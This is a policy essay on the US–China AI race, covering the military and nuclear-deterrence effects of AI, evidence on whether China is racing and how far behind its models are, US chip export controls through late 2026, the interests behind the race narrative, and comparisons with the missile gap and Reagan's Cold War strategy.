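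A country can also lose power as AI improves, even if its own models are good. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* offers a framework for how either Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges. The clearest way for the United States to gain is through its frontier models and chips, if the research loop turns out to be strong. It could lose power if its companies and government agencies were slow to use AI, or if other countries built their economies on cheaper Chinese models.

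China could gain by putting adequate models into its very large industrial base. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. China could lose if progress came to depend on chips it cannot buy, or if the Communist Party restricted useful AI for fear of losing political control. These effects could occur together, so the United States might lead in AI research while China gained more from AI in manufacturing.

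### Weapons and factories

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Chinese projects with a lead in AI would be able "to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that to use such drones, a country with a better model would still have to obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the soldiers and move the equipment to the war. He wants anyone who makes this claim to specify which capability the leader would have, and whether it would survive the other side's countermeasures and the next model release.

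Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw a similar conclusion from work by Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies. They think AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has advanced slowly. According to The Cipher Brief, the US military can also take more than a year to certify a vendor and its model, so a six-month lead could disappear before any soldier used the model. The Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's example of what a technological lead can do, fits this objection because the coalition won with weapons it had already built in large numbers and trained its soldiers to use.

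One reply is that AI might eventually design weapons and run the factories that make them, which would shorten the delay considerably. Another is that cyberattacks need no factories. A state whose AI could break into an enemy's power grid and military networks could use that ability immediately, and Bauschard agrees that this would be a serious advantage if the other side could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. But an attacker cannot be sure how long such access will last, because defenders fix the flaws they find.

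The need for factories also makes a Chinese lead more dangerous than an American lead of the same size. China already has more of the factories and suppliers, so it could turn a new drone design into large numbers of drones faster than the United States could. This manufacturing advantage is a better reason to worry about China than a comparison of test scores. It is also a reason for the United States to invest in manufacturing, which racing to AGI would not replace.

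### Nuclear retaliation

Even far better conventional weapons would not free a country from mutual assured destruction. To dominate a nuclear power completely, the leading country would have to find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, disable the systems used to order a launch, or shoot down whatever the rival fired. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear AI could do these things.

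Missile submarines are the hardest targets because they are quiet and the ocean is very large, but they leave faint traces in sound, magnetism and the movement of water. AI might combine data from thousands of sensors and pick out patterns that no human analyst would notice. In a scenario from a paper on OpenAI's website, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment, the science would be 50 years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's service life. Navies keep submarines for decades, so they could not simply replace the fleet.

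Mobile missile launchers are easier to see because they travel on land. Satellites and drones can photograph large areas, and AI can search the images much faster than people can. A launcher can move after a satellite has photographed it, but AI could shorten the time between finding it and attacking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that autonomous weapons could very quickly destroy command systems and some of the nuclear weapons themselves. AI-assisted hacking could have a similar effect without an explosion.

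The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a joint project of Perry World House and RAND. As Rendall and colleagues summarize him, he argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Some countermeasures are fairly simple. A navy can release decoys that imitate a submarine's noise, and an army can build dummy launchers and hide real ones in tunnels. Outside the atmosphere, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so a missile defence may waste its interceptors on balloons. The defender can also add warheads, and the attacker would then need more interceptors however good its software was.

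The attacker also has to succeed almost everywhere at once, because one surviving submarine could destroy several cities. Suppose the defender has 100 hidden launchers, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying all of them would be below 1%. Even with a 99% chance, at least one would survive nearly two-thirds of the time. These figures assume that the attacks succeed or fail independently. A single flaw shared by all the launchers, for example in their communications software, would greatly improve the attacker's chances, but the attacker could not test the whole plan in advance.

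Fearon's argument therefore seems strongest for submarines and missile defence, where an attacker has to overcome physical obstacles and deploy a great deal of hardware. Even after tenfold progress in the science of sensing, an attacker would still have to place sensors across the Pacific, and the defender could use AI to make submarines harder to find. The argument is weaker for command systems, which depend on computers and communications. The defender might not learn that an attacker had compromised them until it tried to give an order.

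Even then, governments can protect their ability to retaliate. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system known as the "dead hand", and Rendall and colleagues think such systems might tempt weaker nuclear powers again. These measures make a first strike less attractive, but some also make an accidental war more likely. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to launch in a crisis. AI could therefore make nuclear deterrence more dangerous without freeing any country from the threat of retaliation.

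Nuclear weapons would not protect the weaker country from every loss, because threatening nuclear war over export markets or stolen files is not credible, and it may not be credible over an ally's territory either. The American economy is hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, a wider gap than the one Sytsma uses to mark extreme dominance. The United States has used that advantage to isolate North Korea but has not been able to make it disarm. If China gained a large and lasting lead, the United States might lose markets, allies and perhaps a war over Taiwan, while its submarines still deterred an attack on its cities. China would need a reliable way to prevent retaliation before it could dictate terms to the United States, and nobody has shown that better AI would provide one.

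## Whether China is racing, and how far behind it is

Premise 3 combines two claims, that China is racing and that it could win. A country can race with no chance of winning, or stay close behind the leader while mainly pursuing another goal. China in 2026 looks more like the second case. Some of its companies are trying to build AGI, but its government seems to care more about using AI than about reaching AGI first. China's best models are probably less than a year behind the American ones.

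### What China is trying to do

The leaders of some Chinese companies say openly that they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, which might be two, five or ten years away. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI his company's primary objective in early 2025 and later said the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Alibaba has promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Alibaba and Meta among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. These companies are arguably racing in the strict sense, although they compete with each other as much as with Americans.

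The best evidence that the Chinese government is also racing is a 2017 plan in which the State Council set the goal of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies this plan as the origin of American fears of losing an AI race. But the Council wrote the plan years before ChatGPT, and its most concrete targets were for the size of the AI industry, which the Council wanted to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

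Newer Chinese documents put more weight on using AI. The AI Plus policy of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 90% adoption by 2030. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that China's AI work should stress self-reliance and practical application. In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that China is not racing to AGI. They report that most influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and think today's methods are probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they want it.

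China's official statements also express caution about AI's risks. A 2024 party resolution on reform proposed an "AI security oversight system", and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a plan that called for ensuring AI's "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness". A government can easily say such things without acting on them, and "controllability" may refer as much to the party's control over what chatbots say as to human control over AI. The statements are weak evidence that China would slow down for safety, but they don't sound like those of a government that wants AGI regardless of the risk.

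Spending is firmer evidence of whether China is racing. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, for many companies. American technology companies have committed more than $500 billion a year to AI between 2025 and 2027, according to The Cipher Brief. Comparing one state fund with private investment understates Chinese spending, because Chinese companies, banks and local governments spend much more than the fund does. But if the Chinese government believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world, it would probably pay for the largest training runs itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project.

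China's handling of American chips also suggests that it is not sprinting towards AGI. Since December 2025 the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip from its previous generation. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Beijing has limited imports of the chip to make Chinese companies use domestic processors, and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 for permission to enter the mainland. A government sprinting towards AGI would have let them in. Someone who thinks China is racing can reply that Beijing is preparing for a longer contest, in which dependence on American chips would be a fatal weakness. That is a reasonable reading, but it implies that China's leaders do not expect the contest to be decided in the next two or three years.

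All of this evidence is public, and a government that was racing might hide the fact. Rendall and colleagues therefore limit their claim to how China talks and behaves "at any rate in public". They also point out that neither country has imposed the level of secrecy and technology control that surrounded nuclear weapons. A secret project on the scale of the largest American ones would need hundreds of thousands of chips and a large power supply, which would be hard to conceal for long. But a government can change its intentions faster than it can build data centres, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if its leaders come to believe that the United States already is.

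### How far behind its models are

Estimates of China's lag vary. CAISI puts DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. The Cipher Brief puts the gap at two to three months, without giving a source. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A few months earlier, it had estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by about three months. That figure includes American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, though people sometimes quote it as China's lag.

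Analysts can also calculate different gaps in months from the same test scores. Suppose American companies release a model that scores 60% on a test in January and one that scores 80% in July, and a Chinese company releases one that scores 70% in December. The Chinese model is five months behind if an analyst counts from the first American model to beat it, and 11 months behind if she counts from the last one it beats. If she assumes that American AI improved steadily between the two releases and would have reached 70% in April, the Chinese model is eight months behind.

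The size of the gap also depends on the test. In CAISI's September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models came closer to American ones on science and general knowledge questions than on software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more of the problems. Developers in both countries can tune a model to well-known public tests, and distillation may help a model more on familiar questions than on long, unfamiliar tasks. China's lag in the skills needed for cyberattacks is therefore probably longer than chatbot rankings suggest.

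These comparisons leave out unreleased models. American companies use their strongest models internally before they sell them, sometimes for months, and Chinese companies may do the same. If the American companies hold theirs back longer, the true gap is wider than the gap between released models. This matters most if companies can use their strongest models to develop better ones much faster.

### Computing power and adoption

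The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap between models. In Epoch AI's May 2025 data on large AI computing clusters, the United States had about three-quarters of the world total and China about 15%. The data covered only a fraction of all clusters, and companies in China have reasons not to disclose theirs. Epoch AI also counted chips by location rather than by user, so a Chinese laboratory that rents American chips in Malaysia adds to Malaysia's share. UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, describes leading Chinese laboratories using Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips outside China, although American rules prohibit exporting those chips to China.

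Staying close to the frontier takes far fewer chips than leading does. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for the final training run of V3, which it released in December 2024. But with fewer chips for experiments and users, China might stay eight months behind for years and never take the lead. This is the most important limit on China for premise 3, because the argument for racing depends on China being able to win.

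China does better on adoption, though the figures are hard to compare. The Cipher Brief reports that Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, has more than 100 million daily users. That is about 7% of China's population. The Cipher Brief also reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, from which other developers have made over 180,000 variants. Download counts include automatic and repeated downloads, so they are a better measure of a model's popularity with developers than of how much it is used. These figures don't show whether Chinese factories and hospitals benefit more from AI than American ones.

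### How the chip controls work

Under American export controls, a company must apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence to send a controlled item to China, and BIS can refuse. In October 2022 BIS introduced controls on advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and chipmaking. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) later revised these controls. BIS said it aimed to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage". The controls also cover some goods made in other countries. If a factory in Taiwan makes a chip with American technology or tools, the United States may claim the right to decide who can buy it.

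BIS bases the limits on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. After 2022, Nvidia designed chips for its Chinese customers that fell just below the limit, and BIS tightened the rules a year later to stop this. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the government wanted to delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

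President Joe Biden's administration went further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. President Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse applications to sell it, but in January 2026 it began judging them case by case. Sales to China and Macau cannot exceed half the quantity the company ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and the government charges a 25% tariff when they enter the country on their way to China.

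Between December 2025 and May 2026 the administration licensed the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*, a Romanian news article. Far fewer seem to have reached Chinese data centres. Financial Express reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China of the H200 and other chips of its generation in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them. Nvidia has not explained why.

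A day earlier BIS had released a new rule on rented computing power. It took effect on 19 November and formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule. Earlier controls covered chips sent to China or sold to Chinese companies, but, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains, Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Such a cluster would need about five months to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek V3 and would be far too small to train a frontier model of 2026.

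The rule can also apply to chips already in place, since a foreign data centre's operator needs permission if it later starts renting them to Chinese companies on this scale, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it thinks buyers are more likely to pass them on, but it exempts some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

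In early December 2026, American rules still bar Nvidia's newest chips from China and allow H200 sales with a licence, although Nvidia is not making any. The policy is not very consistent, because the administration now wants foreign data centres to need its approval to rent a Chinese company more than about 750 chips, even though it approved the direct sale of nearly 900,000 in half a year. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of the controls as a sign that even the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

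### Whether the controls slow China or push it to catch up

Those who think the controls work can cite evidence from the Chinese companies they target. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Chinese laboratories have also gone to considerable trouble to get around the rules, which they would have little reason to do if domestic chips were as good. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that stopping further controls was "very important for China".

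Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors, because companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the H200 sales by saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The Cipher Brief argues that the controls are losing their effect, because the gap between the two countries' models has shrunk while the controls have been in force.

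That last argument is weak, because the gap might have shrunk more without the controls. The early successes of Chinese models also provide little evidence about the current rules. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits and could legally sell to China until the rules changed a year later. Controls also take time to work. A company can keep using the chips it already has, and it falls behind only when its rivals replace theirs with much better ones.

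Huang's argument is stronger, but it depends on China choosing American chips when it can get them. In 2015, seven years before the first AI chip controls, the Chinese government set targets for making more of its own chips. When the United States offered the H200, China held back imports. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told TechCrunch that China had largely refused the shipments because it preferred to develop its own industry. The controls may well have convinced Chinese leaders that they could never rely on American suppliers, but lifting the controls now would probably not change their minds.

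The effects of export controls also depend on what they restrict. Restrictions on finished chips hurt Chinese AI companies but give Chinese chipmakers more customers. Restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory make it harder for those chipmakers to meet that demand. An official who wants to keep China dependent on American chips might sell it chips but refuse it tools, while one who expects AGI within a few years would refuse both. If AGI is 20 years away, a policy that sets China back three years now but leads it to build a complete chip industry later could leave the United States worse off.

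The controls can also make the rivalry more hostile. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" to the November rule and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China can restrict exports of rare earths and other minerals that American manufacturers need. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. For now, both governments seem to want to avoid escalation. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen days after the rule came out and, by China's account, promised more cooperation on AI.

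### Who benefits from the story of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that China is racing and argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. A Transformer article, based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, sets out much of the evidence. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company faced new regulation after a privacy scandal, warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. The software company Palantir, whose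 chief executive also warned that China might dominate AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

The story has helped companies in other ways. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the link between economic and security goals "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it earns them government patronage. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that the companies use it to ask for energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation. Aschenbrenner, who urged a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy, soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. It was managing more than $1.5 billion when Transformer's article appeared. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, which would hold back some of its competitors. When the congressional commission called for a Manhattan-style AGI program, Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing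 an AI Arms Race* described the commission's evidence as threadbare.

People who doubt the race or oppose the controls also have interests. Nvidia earned billions of dollars from China and lobbied for months to sell the H200 there. Paul Triolo, who argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that early worries about the misuse of AI turned into a policy of slowing China down, works for a consultancy that advises technology companies on doing business with China. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and with close links to Anthropic. The same foundation funded CSET and RAND, which the article names among the groups that shaped President Biden's thinking about AGI and China.

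None of these motives makes a claim false, but the claims need to be checked against independent evidence. A single shared interest also cannot explain the race story, because Anthropic uses it to argue for selling China fewer chips and Nvidia used it to argue for selling more. Parts of the story come from China itself, since the State Council wrote the 2017 plan and Wu announced Alibaba's aim. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics still lack good evidence that the Chinese government wants to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world.

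People's motives matter more when outsiders cannot check their claims. AI companies know more than the public about the pace of their own research, and intelligence agencies know more about China. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with private information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

### The missile gap

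The best-known American example began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 a year or two later. The agencies were estimating Soviet industry's capacity, but many politicians and journalists treated the figures as a forecast of actual production.

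John F. Kennedy made a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. The Air Force, which stood to operate most of the new American missiles, estimated a larger Soviet force than the Army and Navy did. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because U-2 spy planes had found so few missiles. But he could not publish the photographs without revealing the secret flights, and the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union.

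The United States recovered its first satellite film in August 1960, and by September 1961 satellite evidence had led its intelligence agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Probably only about four were operational, so the missile gap was in America's favour. Kennedy's government still expanded its missile force, eventually to 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and publicly announced its superiority in October 1961. A year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for Soviet weakness.

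American agencies have also underestimated a rival's progress. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

The AI gap could be misread in either direction. Americans might overestimate China if they judge it by its best scores on public tests, or mistake a chief executive's boast for government policy. The 1958 error is especially easy to repeat, because China's electricity supply and engineers show what it could do if it raced, but not whether it has decided to race. Americans might underestimate China if they count only the chips inside its borders, or trust American agencies that also promote American AI. Chinese leaders could make the same mistakes about the United States if they take Washington's talk of total dominance as evidence of a secret program, or Trump's chip sales as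 proof that there is none.

Missiles were also easier to count once satellites could see them. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI can't be counted this way and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate, so two governments can look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. But anyone can test a published model, and satellites can photograph data centres and the power stations that supply them. To judge whether China has started to race, American officials can watch whether Beijing moves its best chips from many companies into one project and whether it lets in the H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong.

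## Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union, and how far it fits China and AI

Andreessen cites one historical case to support premise 5, that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible. In his a16z essay he calls his plan "the same strategy President Ronald Reagan used to win the first Cold War", but he does not explain what that strategy was or why it would work against China. Reagan's main orders on the Soviet Union, which are now public, combine pressure with negotiation, and historians still disagree about which did more to end the Cold War.

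### From a slogan to a strategy

The slogan "We win, they lose" goes back to January 1977, four years before Reagan became president, when Richard Allen, later his first national security adviser, visited him in Los Angeles. In an article for the Hoover Institution, Allen recalls Reagan saying that his idea of policy toward the Soviet Union was simple: "We win and they lose." Allen had never heard a major politician talk that way. American presidents in the 1970s had pursued détente, easing tensions through trade and arms agreements. According to the State Department's *1981–1988*, Reagan objected that détente treated the American and Soviet systems as morally equal.

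The remark comes from Allen's memory, and the wording is slightly different when he tells it in Inside Story. It gives a goal but no method. Allen writes that Reagan hoped to outdistance the Soviets until they withdrew from the Cold War or perhaps collapsed, and that Reagan and his advisers worked out the strategy over the next few years.

Reagan set out the strategy in two secret orders called National Security Decision Directives (NSDDs). He approved NSDD 32, *U.S. National Security Strategy*, in May 1982. It lists three ways to limit Soviet military power: building up American forces, reaching "equitable and verifiable arms control agreements", and keeping useful technology from the Soviets.

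Reagan's directive NSDD 32 sought "restraint in Soviet military spending". He wanted to make Moscow "bear the brunt of its economic shortcomings", mainly by refusing it subsidies and technology. The officials who prepared the White House study behind the directive thought Soviet leaders would probably accept sacrifices to keep their forces growing. The directive's aim differs from the popular claim that Reagan planned to bankrupt the Soviet Union by making it spend more on weapons. That claim has some basis, because some people in the Pentagon did hope to provoke wasteful Soviet spending.

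Reagan approved the White House directive *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (NSDD 75) in January 1983. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume III*, treats it as the end of a two-year effort to find a new framework for relations with Moscow after détente. The directive has three elements: resisting Soviet expansion, putting pressure on the Soviet system from within, and negotiating "on the basis of strict reciprocity". It aimed to promote a more pluralistic Soviet Union, but only "within the narrow limits available to us", and did not plan for the country's collapse.

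The Reagan administration also paired threats with offers. It wanted Moscow to learn that aggression would do it more harm than good, and that "genuine restraint" could bring a relationship with important benefits. The administration expected this to take a long time. It told officials to avoid raising hopes of quick progress and to show the public that the policy was not "a blueprint for an open-ended, sterile confrontation". The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV* describes the resulting agenda as arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and relations between the two countries.

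In NSDD 75, Reagan sought closer strategic cooperation with China and approved "substantially liberalized technology transfer" to it, including some military equipment. The Soviet Union therefore had to plan for enemies in both Europe and Asia. China is on much better terms with Russia today than it was with the Soviet Union then.

### Money, technology denial and missile defence

Between 1980 and 1985, American defence budgets rose by 54% after inflation, according to testimony to Congress by Robert Hale (1987) of the Congressional Budget Office. Defence spending rose from 4.8% of national output in 1979 to 6.4% in 1987, still well below the 9 to 11% of the late 1950s and early 1960s. Some of the growth began under President Jimmy Carter. Hale cited estimates that the Soviet Union was spending between 12 and 17% of a much smaller economy on defence.

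Much of the American money paid for better weapons. Between 1981 and 1987 the United States bought 8% more combat aircraft than in the previous seven years and spent 59% more on them. The Congressional Budget Office also reported that critics suspected much of the extra funding had been lost to waste and excessive prices.

Reagan's second tool was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States and its allies used this informal body, founded in 1949 and based in Paris, to agree on what they would not sell to communist countries. By the 1980s its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses. A company that wanted to sell Moscow a listed machine tool had to apply to its own government, which needed the consent of all the other members for the most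 sensitive goods. Each country enforced the rules under its own laws, so a buyer could look for the country with the weakest checks.

NSDD 75 proposed longer lists of controlled exports, more uniform licensing and better enforcement, but it allowed trade in non-strategic goods such as grain. Reagan had already lifted Carter's embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981. Allied governments also limited how far he could restrict trade. In 1982 he tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. Several allied governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, resisted, and he backed down that November in return for an agreement to work out a common policy on trade with the Soviet Union.

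Nathan Hitchen (2021), in *To Compete with China, Take a Page from the Reagan Playbook*, credits CoCom with obstructing Soviet efforts to obtain microelectronics. But in the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary evaded CoCom's export controls and sold the Soviet Union large milling machines for making submarine propellers, with computer controls from a Norwegian company. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had started getting quieter before it. CoCom closed in 1994, and Hitchen considers its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, much weaker because it mostly restricts conventional arms and isn't aimed at China.

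In March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program for destroying Soviet missiles in flight, partly with lasers and interceptors in space. Critics called it Star Wars. Reagan hoped it would make nuclear weapons obsolete. The United States spent about $30 billion on it over the next decade but never built the system.

Soviet leaders immediately accused Reagan of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. A missile shield too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop many of the missiles left after an American first strike had destroyed most of them on the ground. American intelligence analysts reasoned similarly about Soviet defences in 1983. This is an example of a security dilemma, because each government saw its own shield as protection and the other's as preparation for a first strike.

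### The war scare and the turn to negotiation

US-Soviet relations deteriorated in 1983. Soviet intelligence officers had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which officers rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for US air forces in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response.

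The danger of the exercise is still disputed. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles argues that Soviet leaders did not think an attack was imminent. The exercise is a warning in either case, because American officials did not know at the time how Moscow was interpreting it.

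In November 1983 Reagan wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders seemed "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should reassure them without going soft. On 16 January 1984, less than a year after calling the Soviet Union an evil empire, he gave a gentler speech calling for a policy of "realism, strength, and dialogue". In it he imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple and discovering how much they had in common.

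The speech was less of a reversal than it looked. Reagan now put more effort into talking, but he had written to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev by hand in April 1981, and NSDD 75 already provided for negotiations. His advisers had started work on a speech of this kind before Able Archer, and he was about to run for re-election.

Reagan had little success until Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. When the two met in Geneva that November, they agreed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They met again in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986 and nearly agreed to abolish all their nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI research to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without a deal. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, studied the summit in the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.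 He found missed opportunities and misunderstandings, but he believes that SDI had some part in ending the Cold War.

At Reykjavik, Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev did not believe him, and pointed out that the Americans would not even share equipment for dairies. Aschenbrenner proposes that the US win the race to superintelligence and then offer China a share of the benefits. Chinese leaders would have a similar reason to doubt that offer, because it would come from a country that would not sell them its best chips.

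In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped requiring limits on SDI as a condition for an agreement on medium-range missiles. That December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors visited bases at short notice and watched the missiles being destroyed. For 13 years the United States could also keep inspectors outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and the Soviets could do the same at a plant in Utah.

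The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is good evidence for both pressure and diplomacy. In 1981, when the Soviet Union had many of these missiles and the United States had none in Europe, Reagan proposed that both sides give them up, and Moscow refused. NATO began deploying its own missiles in late 1983, which gave the Soviets something to gain from a ban. But they first responded by walking out of the talks, and they accepted Reagan's proposal only under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

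### How the Soviet Union answered missile defence

SDI is the best test of the claim that American technology forced the Soviets to give in. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, by the Russian arms control researcher Pavel Podvig, draws on Soviet documents kept by Vitalii Kataev, a senior defence industry adviser at Communist Party headquarters. Soviet leaders were worried about SDI, but a commission of Soviet scientists, officers and industry officials had advised them that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

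Soviet weapons designers welcomed the American program and used it to ask for money. In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large research programs, one for ground-based missile defences and the other for defences and weapons in space. Most of the projects in them had existed before 1985. For example, work on a space laser called Skif had begun in 1976. The government made no commitment to deploy any of these systems and asked only for the technical basis to build a layered defence, if it needed one, by 1995.

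Over time the Soviets focused on cheaper responses to SDI, such as better missiles and anti-satellite weapons. In the mid-1980s they started several new missile projects to counter a system like SDI. Podvig (2013) therefore rejects the argument that SDI persuaded the Soviets that investing in missiles was futile.

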